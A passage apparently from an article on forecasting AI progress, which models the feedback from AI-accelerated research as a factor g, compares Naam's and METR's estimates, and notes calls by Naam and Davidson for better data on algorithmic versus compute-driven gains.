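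One way to interpret his figure is that each unit of progress leads to another *g* units through better AI, which lead to *g*² more, and so on. If *g* is below one, the total is 1/(1 − *g*). Feedback that is 5 to 10 times too weak means a *g* of 0.1 to 0.2, which would increase total progress by 11–25%.

On the same reading, METR's central estimate implies somewhat stronger feedback. If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, *g* is above 0.25. At the low end of METR's range, a 1.3-fold increase, *g* could be as low as 0.12, which agrees with Naam. These minimum values are well below the threshold of one, but they describe the loop's current strength, and *g* could rise as AI takes over more of the research.

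Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. He and Davidson both want better data. Davidson asks companies to publish how their newest methods perform with the previous year's compute, which would help separate the gains due to better algorithms from those due to larger training runs.
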